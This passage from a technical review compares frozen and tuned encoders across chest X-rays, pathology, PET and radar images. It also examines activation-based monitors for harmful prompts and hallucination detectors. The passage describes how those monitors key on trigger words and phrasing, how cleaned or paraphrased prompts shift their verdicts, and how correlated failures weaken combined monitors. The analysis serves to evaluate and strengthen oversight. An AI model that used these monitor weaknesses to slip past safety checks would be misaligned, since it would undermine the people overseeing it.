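The same test gives better evidence about larger marks. At 16 and 32 pixels, region probes scored between 0.692 and 0.994, and whole-image embeddings scored between 0.505 and 0.895. If the choice of regions had produced the high scores, region probes should have scored high on the 4-pixel marks too. So pooling probably loses signals that are at least as large as a patch. The signal from the smallest marks could still be lost in the input, the encoder or the pooling. Muthyala and colleagues rule out the input because the region probes succeeded, but it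 is unclear whether they did succeed on these marks.

An easy and useful check would be to repeat the region test with the same choice of regions but without planting anything. Any AUROC clearly above 0.5 would then come from the regions themselves.

### Real lesions, by size

The team also tested the encoders on ChestX-Det10, a set of 3,543 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Linear probes on the whole-image embeddings had to detect whether a picture contained a calcification, a nodule or a mass. The team then split each type of lesion at its median size. The ranges cover the five encoders:

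| Lesion | Typical width | AUROC, smaller half | AUROC, larger half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 28 pixels | 0.574–0.689 | 0.686–0.831 |
| Nodule | 45 pixels | 0.605–0.661 | 0.689–0.854 |
| Mass | 147 pixels | 0.627–0.783 | 0.665–0.936 |

Scores were lower for small lesions than for large ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type, by 0.118 on average. RAD-DINO had the widest gap, scoring 0.611 on small nodules and 0.854 on large ones. The figures for masses are uncertain because the test set has only 31. Small lesions are also harder for any detector, and the team did not run a fine-tuned network on these images, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the frozen encoders.

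RAD-DINO did much better here than its results on planted blurs would suggest. In a second test, which compared pictures with and without a lesion, its whole-image embedding beat DINOv2's on all three lesion types, by 0.11 to 0.30. Some of that advantage may come from RAD-DINO's pretraining, which included pictures from the same NIH collection. But an encoder can also fail to register an artificial blur and still record lesions, particularly if its pretraining blurred pictures at random. Planted signals can show what an encoder misses, but they don't reliably predict which encoder will be best at finding disease.

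Region probes reached AUROCs of 0.899 to 0.991 on real lesions, compared with 0.562 to 0.862 for the whole-image embeddings. The comparison regions, which the team does describe here, were random boxes of the same area from images without that type of lesion. These lesions are mostly in the lungs, but a random box can land on a shoulder or the abdomen, so a probe can score well partly by recognising lung tissue.

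With region probes, the difference between small and large lesions almost vanished. Muthyala and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes recover small lesions. But a probe that recognised the location rather than the lesion would produce the same result, because location is a poor indicator of a lesion's size. Boxes at matching positions in other patients' X-rays would be a fairer comparison.

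Even if the region scores are accurate, a deployed monitor has no box marking the region to score. Muthyala and colleagues state this limit and regard finding the region as a substantial problem that they have not solved. A rough calculation shows how much having to search can reduce detection. An X-ray 1,024 pixels across has room for about 1,300 boxes the size of a typical calcification. Suppose a region probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on single boxes, its scores are normally distributed, and the boxes are independent. The monitor scores every box and raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold. To keep false alarms to 5% of healthy patients, the threshold has to be so high that the box with the lesion passes it only about 5% of the time. Neighbouring boxes resemble each other, so the effective number of independent boxes is smaller, but even if it is just 100, the box with the lesion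 passes only 17% of the time.

A builder could instead train a head that learns which patches to weight more heavily. Muthyala and colleagues point to CheXFound, a chest X-ray model with such a head that outperformed other frozen encoders at recognising several diseases.

### Harmless prompts with harmful wording

An experimenter can remove what makes a sentence harmful and keep most of its words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this to test monitors that use a language model's activations. Their encoders were seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion weights. They trained a support vector machine, a common type of small classifier, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last layer's activations at each prompt's last token.

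Each training set combined up to 500 harmless prompts from one collection with up to 500 harmful prompts from another. The monitors were right more than 98% of the time on held-out prompts from the same two collections. The team then used prompts from other sources to test monitors trained on one of two harmful collections and Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions.

| Test collection | Correct answer | Accuracy |
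|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | Both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a monitor's accuracy on them is the share of prompts it catches. One monitor, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, missed more than 99% of the prompts in both. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

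Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that here weighs how often words and short phrases appear in each class, did nearly as well when training and test prompts came from the same collections. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A high score on these collections is therefore no evidence that a monitor detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Next, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and keep the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for instance, became "How to make a bread". A monitor that detects harm should let these cleaned prompts through. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, which kept the harmless meaning but changed the phrasing. These are the accuracies on AdvBench:

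| Encoder | Original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Cleaned prompts are harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means that 75.6% of them were falsely flagged. Across four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the false alarm rate on cleaned prompts ranged from 63% to 92%. The monitors also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to include alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the monitors had learned trigger words and phrasing patterns instead of harm.

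### A missing feature or a badly trained head

The heads could separate the training data without learning anything deeper, because collections from different sources differ in topic, length and form. Alpaca consists largely of commands, while one of the harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions. A head trained on these two could do well by classifying questions as harmful. Most AdvBench prompts are commands, so such a head would miss nearly all of them. That may be why monitors trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15% of AdvBench, while those trained on the other harmful collection caught 12% to 43%.

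The cleaning method also has flaws. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some cleaned prompts may therefore look like misspelled harmful ones, which a cautious monitor might reasonably flag. Paraphrasing probably removed many of these odd words along with the original phrasing, so the recovery in accuracy does not show that phrasing alone was responsible.

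GPT-4o's style may also have contributed to the recovery. An earlier OpenAI model generated the Alpaca prompts, so the paraphrases may have resembled the harmless half of the training set regardless of topic. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would test this. If the monitors let those paraphrases through too, they were probably responding to the style.

Another objection is that Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the default threshold but no AUROC. If every score on a new collection drops by the same amount, a monitor can miss nearly all the harmful prompts while still ranking them above the harmless ones, and a new threshold would fix the problem.

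A later experiment addresses both the training data and the threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest, where harmful prompts contain the same alarming words as the harmless ones. On prompt types left out of training, probes on four language models reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. So the activations contain information about harm that simple text features miss, and a linear head can learn to use it from fewer than 450 well-chosen prompts.

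But the probes did much worse on 2,474 prompts from other sources. Their AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one set caught only 19% to 34% in the other. A bad threshold may explain many of the misses that Wang and colleagues found, but Tsatsos's results suggest that the ranking probably got worse too.

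Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models whether each prompt was harmful. The models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, on collections where the monitors had often failed. The models can therefore recognise the harm when asked. But the question changes what they compute, and their activations for the prompt alone may not contain the answer.

Tests of other layers and heads were inconclusive. Monitors on the first, middle and last layers caught 23% to 46% of AdvBench prompts. Monitors that used logistic regression or a small neural network instead of a support vector machine still raised false alarms on roughly 70% to 77% of the cleaned prompts. But all these heads learned from the same sort of narrow data, and a more flexible head can learn the same shortcut as a simple one.

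The team also plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most, and the original and cleaned prompts lay close together. This is weak evidence that the activations lack information about the difference between the prompts, because a linear head can use a direction in which the activations vary only slightly.

A better test would train the head on harmful prompts paired with cleaned versions labelled harmless, then test it on pairs from new topics. If the head could tell the harmful prompts from the cleaned ones, the embedding already contained the feature and the head had needed better examples. If several types of head failed despite plenty of such pairs, there would be a strong case for another layer, another encoder or fine-tuning. Tsatsos's use of XSTest comes close to this test, and the results suggest that poor training data caused much of the failure.

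### Comparing a probe with the text alone

Anyone building a text monitor can run the word-count comparison, since it needs only the existing training and test sets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (*PARALLAX*, 2026) ran a similar check on detectors of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. They evaluated 22 detection methods on six test sets, using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and ran the leading methods on 11 other models.

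Four of the test sets supply a correct answer and a hallucinated one instead of letting the model write its own. For these, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that uses only the overlap in wording between the hallucinated answer and a reference answer, and nothing from inside the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the general-knowledge set HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

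DRIFT, a probe that uses the changes in a model's activations from layer to layer, scored 0.96 on HaluEval. Its score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers, because most of its apparent skill had come from how the test was built.

A strong text baseline means that a test set is too easy to prove much, but it doesn't show that a particular probe relies on the wording. SAPLMA, an older single-layer probe, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so it evidently made little use of the wording differences that gave the baseline 0.98. The rerun with live answers is better evidence about DRIFT because it removed the suspected cue and measured how well DRIFT did without it.

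Some probes did well without that cue. On HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached about 0.91. They give two figures for the text baseline there, 0.77 and about 0.50, so the probes lead by at least 0.14. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from supplied documents, both probes scored slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu put every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on that set, but their own results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. They also give conflicting scores for DRIFT on the medical questions, 0.55 and 0.89, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

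They also trained DRIFT on each test set and tested it on the others. Of the 30 pairings, the best had an AUROC of 0.725 and most were close to 0.5. As with the monitors for harmful prompts, a good score on one test set was a poor predictor of the score on another.

Answer length is an even simpler text baseline than word counts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often matched or beat more complicated detectors. A builder can check whether a detector relies on length by comparing only answers of similar length. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this for a hallucination probe, on data where length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained very little of its performance.

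## Medical imaging: frozen encoders compared with tuned ones

Planted signals can reveal a blind spot, but a builder also needs to know how much freezing the encoder lowers performance on real findings. Researchers in medical imaging measure this by training one model with its encoder frozen and another with its encoder tuned, using the same images, labels and split between training and test patients. If everything else matches, the difference in test scores is the effect of freezing. Often it doesn't, because many teams compare a large frozen encoder with a smaller tuned one, or give the tuned model more varied training images.

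Missing a finding in these benchmarks is comparable to a safety monitor missing a harmful prompt. The finding is often small, most inputs lack it, and the people who trained the encoder usually did not have it in mind. But unlike a tumour, someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try to get past a classifier by rephrasing the prompt. Findings are also far more common in these datasets than harmful prompts are in chatbot traffic, so the scores are weak evidence about a monitor that has to work at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The benchmarks are more useful for judging whether an encoder's vectors hold fine detail in a form that a head can use.

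### A large frozen encoder against small tuned ones

*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* compares the largest DINOv3, kept frozen, with two fully fine-tuned networks about 75 times smaller. The seven datasets contain 816,183 chest X-rays in total. All the encoders were pretrained only on non-medical images. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over each dataset's findings, and the tuned score is the best of five tuned models.

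| Dataset | Frozen, 224 pixels | Best tuned, 224 pixels | Frozen, 512 pixels | Best tuned, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedi-CXR (Vietnam, children) | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.694 | 0.741 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.828 | 0.902 | 0.868 | 0.905 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.893 |
| CheXpert (US) | 0.768 | 0.805 | 0.789 | 0.825 |
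| MIMIC-CXR (US) | 0.771 | 0.812 | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 0.838 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.885 |

The frozen encoder trails the best of five tuned models by 3.4 to 7.4 AUROC points (0.01 each) at 224 pixels and by 3.1 to 4.7 points at 512. Choosing the best model by test score slightly overstates the advantage of tuning, but the choice hardly matters because the frozen encoder scored below 69 of the 70 tuned results across the seven datasets and two image sizes.

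The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the team did not tune the large DINOv3 or freeze the small networks. Some of the gap may also come from pooling. The frozen encoder's head received a single vector per picture, and the experiments with marks planted in X-rays suggest that pooling can lose details that the patch vectors keep.

The amount of tuning also matters. On three of the datasets, the team tuned the small networks with LoRA, and they scored 1.3 to 5.1 points lower than with full fine-tuning. In 9 of these 15 cases, the LoRA-tuned network also scored below the large frozen DINOv3. The team used only one LoRA setting and, in the transformer networks, adapted only the attention layers, so LoRA with more trainable parameters might have scored higher.

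Increasing the input resolution from 224 to 512 pixels raised the frozen encoder's score by 0.6 to 4.0 points. On CheXpert, this cut its deficit against the best tuned 224-pixel network from 3.7 points to 1.6. Among the tuned networks, the best scores rose by 3.5 points for small lesions but only 0.2 for large structures such as an enlarged heart, as expected if shrinking an image removes small details. A further increase to 1,024 pixels brought a significant gain in only 2 of 15 tests.

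Errors in training labels can reduce performance more than freezing the encoder does. On VinDr-CXR, the frozen encoder trails the best tuned model by 3.7 points, while a tuned DINOv3 network lost 5.6 points when the training labels were deliberately corrupted at a rate of 10%. The frozen encoder was not tested with corrupted labels, so it is unclear which approach handles them better.

To see whether the results held at other hospitals, the team trained the small networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, using the seven findings that all three datasets label. At 512 pixels, the scores were 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than in the internal tests. Every model in this test was tuned, so the study does not show whether the gap between frozen and tuned encoders persists at another hospital. The tuned networks' losses were smaller than the frozen encoder's deficit, so a reversal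 is unlikely, but a frozen encoder might lose less than they did, which would narrow the gap.

### Where features learned from photographs are enough

*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller versions of DINOv3, all kept frozen, on many kinds of scan. On chest X-rays, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.787 for 14 conditions, compared with 0.777 for the medical encoder BiomedCLIP. For pneumonia, BiomedCLIP scored higher, with 0.883 against 0.871. On chest CT scans, the team ran DINOv3 on each slice and averaged the results, which gave 0.798 across 18 abnormalities. This was well above the 0.731 of CT-CLIP, a model pretrained on CT scans.

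DINOv3 did much worse on microscope slides of tissue, where the task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Two versions of DINOv3 scored 0.805 and 0.840, no better than ResNet-50, an older network pretrained on photographs. UNI and CONCH, two encoders pretrained on tissue slides, scored 0.965 and 0.961. Every encoder fed the same type of pooling and head, so the difference most likely comes from pretraining. UNI still scored 0.932 on slides from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. A builder with this task could switch to an encoder pretrained on tissue slides and leave it frozen.

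DINOv3's worst results came from outlining neurons in electron microscope images and tumours in PET scans, which show metabolic activity instead of anatomy. For neurons, Liu and colleagues used an error score that is zero for a perfect outline. The largest DINOv3 model they tested had three to five times the error of the best purpose-built network, and the smallest had seven to thirteen times the error. For PET, they used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale of 0 to 100. On whole-body scans, the best DINOv3 model scored 14.5, compared with 62.5 for the best purpose-built network. On head and neck scans, the scores were 40.1 and 55.9.

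Liu and colleagues suggest that encoders trained on photographs capture shapes well but miss fine texture and metabolic signals. This is plausible, but their test cannot separate this explanation from others. The purpose-built networks trained all their weights on the task, while DINOv3 kept its weights frozen, used a small decoder and processed one slice at a time. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

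### Telling dividing cells apart

Frozen tissue encoders can find tumours, but they do much worse on the details of single cells. Pathologists count mitotic figures, which are cells in the middle of dividing, to judge how aggressive a tumour is. Many other cells look similar. Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained linear probes and LoRA on the same encoders, which the X-ray study did not do. Their main dataset has 11,051 mitotic figures and 9,501 lookalikes from five types of tumour in humans and dogs. They trained each model on one tumour type, then tested it on new images of that type and on the other four. These are the AUROCs for five of the seven encoders:

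| Encoder | Frozen, same tumour type | Frozen, other types | LoRA, same tumour type | LoRA, other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Virchow2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| UNI | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Phikon | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| DINOv3, small version | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The first four encoders learned from tissue slides. On new tumour types, H-optimus-0's score fell by 0.13 when frozen and by 0.02 when tuned with LoRA. The feature-distortion theorem would suggest the opposite, but it concerns encoders whose features already suit the task, and these features evidently did not give a linear head enough to work with. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 0.87 on the tumour type it was trained on and 0.74 on the others. Its score fell as much as the frozen H-optimus-0's, but it still beat every frozen encoder on the new types.

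Some of LoRA's lead may come from training on randomly altered copies of each image, since the probes were trained on only a single unaltered version. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so altered copies probably help most on unfamiliar tumours. A builder could give a frozen encoder the same advantage by embedding several altered copies of each training image and training the probe on all of them.

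LoRA was also less consistent. When Ammeling and colleagues trained on all five tumour types together, the standard deviation of AUROC across runs was 0.09 for UNI and 0.13 for Phikon, so some runs must have performed very poorly. The probe scores from this experiment look unreliable. For every encoder, they match the scores from a second, much larger dataset to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The tests across tumour types do not have this problem.

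In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models*, Banerjee, Weiss and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task of separating normal mitoses from atypical ones, in which cell division has gone wrong. They trained only on human breast cancer and tested on three datasets. The ranges below cover seven tissue encoders, each tested frozen and then tuned with LoRA, and three networks pretrained on photographs and tuned in full.

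| Test set | Frozen, linear probe | LoRA | Photograph networks, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, same collection | 0.64–0.69 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Breast cancer, another collection | 0.62–0.71 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Six other tumour types | 0.59–0.65 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.76–0.88 |

LoRA beat the probe on frozen embeddings for every encoder and every test set, so pretraining on millions of tissue images did not remove the need for tuning. Once the models were tuned, that pretraining brought no clear benefit, since LoRA on tissue encoders did not differ significantly from full tuning of networks pretrained on photographs.

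Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the probes failed because many of the encoders had not been pretrained on tissue at the high magnification used here. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Virchow2's pretraining included that magnification and its probes did about as badly as the others in both studies.

Pooling is another possible cause. For most encoders, Ammeling and colleagues gave the probe only the summary vector, which may contain little information about the shape of one cell's chromosomes even if the patch vectors do. LoRA can train the encoder to include that information in the summary vector. Neither team trained a head on the patch vectors, so better pooling might close much of the gap with the encoder still frozen.

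Even the tuned models made many mistakes. On the six other tumour types, the network with the best AUROC, 0.88, detected 65% of the 219 atypical mitoses and wrongly flagged 11% of the 1,888 normal ones, which is about 76 misses and 208 false alarms. Some of these errors may come from disputed labels, since all five pathologists agreed on only 70% of the cells. Banerjee and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for every dataset, and a lower one might have caught more atypical cells.

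### Pretraining on the right kind of scan

A builder who wants to keep the encoder frozen can choose one pretrained on the kind of image the task uses. De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DINOv2 for PET*, using PET scans, on which DINOv3 had failed. They pretrained an encoder on 4,194 PET scans, converting each into four 2D projections that record the brightest point along every line of sight. They compared it with a DINOv2 encoder trained on 142 million photographs and with OmniRad, trained on 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound slices. All three encoders were about the same size and stayed frozen, and each task used the same type of head for all of them.

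The PET encoder outlined tumours better than both of the others in all 30 combinations of training split and number of labels, although Dice scores were low for every encoder. On a second task, sorting scans into normal and abnormal, it led by 0.055 AUROC when the heads had 10% of the training labels, but tied with the photograph encoder when they had all of them. So the photograph encoder's vectors contained information about abnormal scans, but a head needed more examples to use it. The head in this test also learned how to weight the tokens, which may have helped it find small lesions.

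The third task was to predict which patients with head and neck cancer would relapse first. The score is the probability that, given two patients, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who relapses sooner. From images alone, the PET encoder scored 0.617 and the other two encoders scored 0.558 and 0.564. Adding clinical data such as age and treatment raised the PET encoder's score to 0.634, compared with 0.623 for clinical data alone. The PET encoder had an advantage because its pretraining had included these patients' scans, though without labels.

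De Maeyer and colleagues did not tune any of the three encoders, so it is unclear whether the right pretraining closes the gap to a tuned encoder. They cite a public competition on the relapse task, where the top two entries scored 0.658 and 0.602. Both entries used clinical data and networks trained in full on three-dimensional PET and CT scans. The frozen PET encoder's 0.634 falls between these scores, but it was measured on different test patients, so the comparison is rough.

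OmniRad did no better overall than the photograph encoder, and the team concludes that the difference between anatomy and metabolic activity matters more than the difference between medical and ordinary pictures. But OmniRad was trained on about a hundredth as many images as the photograph encoder, which could have cancelled out any benefit of medical pretraining. The team also scaled the PET values differently for the PET encoder than for the other two, so some of the PET encoder's lead may come from the scaling.

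The projections can also hide a small lesion behind a bright organ, so that the lesion never reaches any encoder.

### Rare findings and shared misses

Most of these scores are averages, which can hide a failure on one finding. If an encoder's AUROC on one of 14 findings drops from 0.80 to 0.60, the average falls by only about 0.014. The X-ray study reports the frozen encoder's scores only as averages over findings, so we can't tell whether small lesions account for most of its deficit. In Liu and colleagues' test on pictures from a swallowed camera, one version of DINOv3 evidently did much worse on rare categories. Its F1 score was 0.777 when common categories counted for more, but 0.551 when all 11 counted equally.

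Comparing the gap between frozen and tuned encoders across studies is also risky. The X-ray team used images of up to 1,024 pixels and a two-layer head, while the mitosis teams used 224-pixel images and linear heads. The teams also added LoRA matrices of different sizes to different layers. The wider gap for mitoses may partly reflect these choices.

An average also doesn't show whether two encoders miss the same cases, which matters to a builder who combines frozen encoders in the hope of catching more. Choi, Kim and colleagues checked this in *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), using 11 public encoders on five outlining tasks, including bowel polyps, brain tumours and one chamber of the heart. They trained four small heads on each frozen encoder from different random starting points. They counted a case as a failure if its Dice score was in the lowest third of all scores for that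 task.

If M models have an average correlation ρ between their failures, they are worth about

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models. Groups of four different encoders were worth 1.56 to 2.92 on average, depending on the task. Working backwards, this means correlations of about 0.52 and 0.12.

Suppose four monitors each miss a third of harmful inputs, and an alarm from any one of them is enough. If their misses were independent, all four would miss the same input 1.2% of the time. If their misses were correlated, this would rise to 3.5% at a correlation of 0.12 and 15% at 0.52, under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial). In each case, four monitors would miss less than half as many inputs as one, but they would also raise more false alarms.

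The choice of encoders strongly affects how independent the failures are. In a wider test with 17 encoders, heads trained on the same encoder had Dice scores that correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, so retraining the head adds almost no independence. The correlation was 0.40 to 0.75 for different encoders from one family and 0.19 to 0.65 for encoders from different families. Fine-tuning did not reliably make the failures more independent, and the correlation between different encoders sometimes rose. Choi and colleagues measured outline quality rather than missed alarms, but a builder can calculate the same correlations for any set of monitors from a list of the harmful test cases each one missed.

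## Radar and satellite images: encoders trained on a different kind of sensor

Medical encoders pretrained on the right kind of scan often beat general ones, but few studies of them also fine-tuned the same encoder on labels. One radar study made that comparison, testing a single encoder as released, after further training on unlabelled radar images, and after fine-tuning on labels. The results help show whether an encoder fails because it was never trained on images from the sensor, or because it was trained on them without learning the differences the task depends on.

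### How a radar image differs from a photograph

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from microwave echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses to one side as it flies and records the strength and timing of the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path, as if one long antenna had received them. Pixels are bright where the scene sends much of the pulse back, so a metal corner looks white, while calm water looks black because it reflects the pulse away. Echoes from many small surfaces within one pixel interfere with each other, which covers the image in grain called speckle. Tall objects seem to lean towards the radar because their tops are nearer to it, and they cast shadows where no pulse arrives. A tank may show up as a few bright spots beside a dark patch.

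Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* that many public radar datasets keep only the strength of each echo and drop its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. In these datasets, a harm that shows only in the phase is lost before any encoder runs.

### Sixteen frozen encoders on radar images of vehicles

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) compared 16 frozen encoders on ten tasks. Each task was to identify which of 10, 40 or 50 vehicle types a radar image showed. The head was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the training image with the most similar embedding. It has no weights to train, so the score depends almost entirely on which images the encoder gives similar embeddings.

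| Frozen encoder | Weights | Pretraining images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base version | 86 million | Photographs | 29.5% |
| DINOv3, largest version | 6.7 billion | Photographs | 34.4% |
| SARATR-X, better of two versions | 66 million | Photographs, then radar | 44.6% |
| SAR-SimCLR | 11 million | Radar | 60.3% |
| DINOv2, base version, trained further | 86 million | Photographs, then about 110,000 radar images | 61.6% |
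| The same, with images from the benchmark | 86 million | As above, plus about 68,000 radar images | 79.6% |

Size made little difference among the photograph encoders. The largest DINOv3 has 78 times as many weights as the base DINOv2 but scored only five points higher. A radar encoder about 600 times smaller beat that DINOv3 by 26 points. Continued pretraining on 110,000 radar images more than doubled DINOv2's score. Inkawhich gathered the images from public collections of ships, land cover and some vehicles, and trained on them with DINOv2's label-free method.

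In one of the ten tasks, the training images are computer simulations of ten military vehicles, and the test images are real radar measurements of the same vehicles. Inkawhich plotted DINOv2's original embeddings in two dimensions and found that they grouped the images by origin, simulated or measured, instead of by vehicle. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence by itself, but the accuracy results support it. DINOv2 scored 20.6%, when guessing would give about 10%, and 59.5% after continued pretraining.

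Training on satellite photographs did not prepare DINOv3 for radar images as well as training on web images did. Meta's version trained on about 500 million satellite photographs averaged 25.6%, compared with 30.8% for the web version of the same size. Inkawhich suggests that an encoder learns about whole scenes from satellite photographs, whereas these tasks require the knowledge of objects that it gets from web images. The web version also trained on more than three times as many images, so the subject matter may not fully explain the gap.

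### Test images in the pretraining data

The rise from 61.6% to 79.6% overstates the benefit of continued pretraining, because the encoder had already adapted to some of the images on which Inkawhich tested it. The extra 68,000 images came, without their labels, from the training set of one benchmark task. Some of them also appear in the test sets of other tasks, which use the same vehicles under changed conditions, such as a new viewing angle or a more cluttered background. Inkawhich acknowledges this overlap and argues that some users do have their test images in advance, but a monitor that screens new inputs as they arrive does not.

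Part of the gain is real, though. On the five tasks with changed conditions, average accuracy rose from 44.4% to 70.0%. On the three tasks from older datasets, which had contributed no images to pretraining, it rose from 80.8% to 87.5%, which removed about a third of the errors.

Chen and colleagues warn that such overlap is hard to avoid in radar research, because there are few public datasets and teams use the same ones for pretraining and testing. Their November 2026 benchmark rates 76 vision encoders on a five-level scale. Encoders built for radar have the highest average rating on radar tasks, followed by those trained on radar along with other sensors, and then by those not trained on radar at all.

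The ranking matches Inkawhich's results but adds little independent evidence, because Chen and colleagues did not run the encoders. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol proposed most of the scores after reading the published papers, and human reviewers made the final decisions. Only 30% of the task rating depends on how well an encoder's features transfer to radar. The rest depends on how many tasks were covered, how strong the rivals in the comparisons were, and whether enough was published for others to repeat the work. Any overlap between pretraining and test data in the original papers also affects the ratings.

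### Other heads, and tuning on labels

Inkawhich then gave four of the encoders better heads and fine-tuned them. These are average accuracies over the same ten tasks, in percent:

| Encoder | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe | Two-layer head | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, photographs only | 29.5 | 36.6 | 47.5 | 71.7 | 70.5 |
| SARATR-X | 43.2 | 42.7 | 56.8 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
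| DINOv2 plus 110,000 radar images | 61.6 | 54.7 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| The same, with benchmark images | 79.6 | 75.3 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 79.1 |

The original DINOv2's frozen vectors contained more information about vehicles than its first score suggested. A two-layer head raised accuracy by 18 points with the encoder still frozen. But LoRA added another 24 points, which is strong evidence that the frozen vectors were limiting the classifier's accuracy.

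With LoRA, the encoder trained only on photographs came within two points of the one also trained on 110,000 radar images. With both encoders frozen under a nearest-neighbour head, the gap was 32 points. Tuning on plenty of labels can evidently make up for most of what pretraining left out. An encoder's frozen score can therefore be a poor guide when choosing one to fine-tune. SARATR-X trailed the radar-trained DINOv2 by 18 points with a nearest-neighbour head but slightly beat it after full fine-tuning.

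The tuned models did badly under changed conditions, which the averages obscure. After full fine-tuning, the original DINOv2 correctly identified 99% of vehicles when training and test conditions matched. Its accuracy fell to 24.3% when the training images had simple backgrounds and the test images had complex ones, and to 24.2% when the test vehicles faced directions absent from the training images. Radar pretraining on the 110,000 images barely helped with the change in backgrounds, raising the fully tuned model's accuracy to 25.2%. It helped much more when the training images were simulated, raising accuracy from 56.5% to 72.4%.

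LoRA often scored higher than full fine-tuning on new viewing directions. With the encoder that had seen benchmark images, LoRA scored 66.0% and full fine-tuning scored 43.7%. Kumar and colleagues' theorem on feature distortion would predict a loss like this when an encoder with good features is fully fine-tuned on narrow data. But Inkawhich used a learning rate of 0.001 for every method, which is high for full fine-tuning, and a lower rate might have preserved the features.

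### When the satellite changes

A builder may have labels from one sensor and need to monitor images from another. *GeoCrossBench* (Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 14 encoders on ten satellite datasets that cover land use, crops, floods and buildings. The images are made up of bands, and each band records either one range of wavelengths, such as red light or near infrared, or one type of radar signal. The team trained each model on optical bands, once with the encoder frozen and once with full fine-tuning.

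Full fine-tuning gave a higher average for all 14 encoders when the test images had the same bands as the training images, and also when they had those bands plus new ones. When no band overlapped, for instance when a model trained on colour pictures received radar, five encoders did better frozen. The scores combine several accuracy measures on a scale of 100:

| Encoder | Same bands, frozen | Same bands, tuned | No shared bands, frozen | No shared bands, tuned |
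|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
| Panopticon | 59.4 | 60.0 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| DOFA | 55.4 | 61.3 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| CROMA | 45.0 | 49.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
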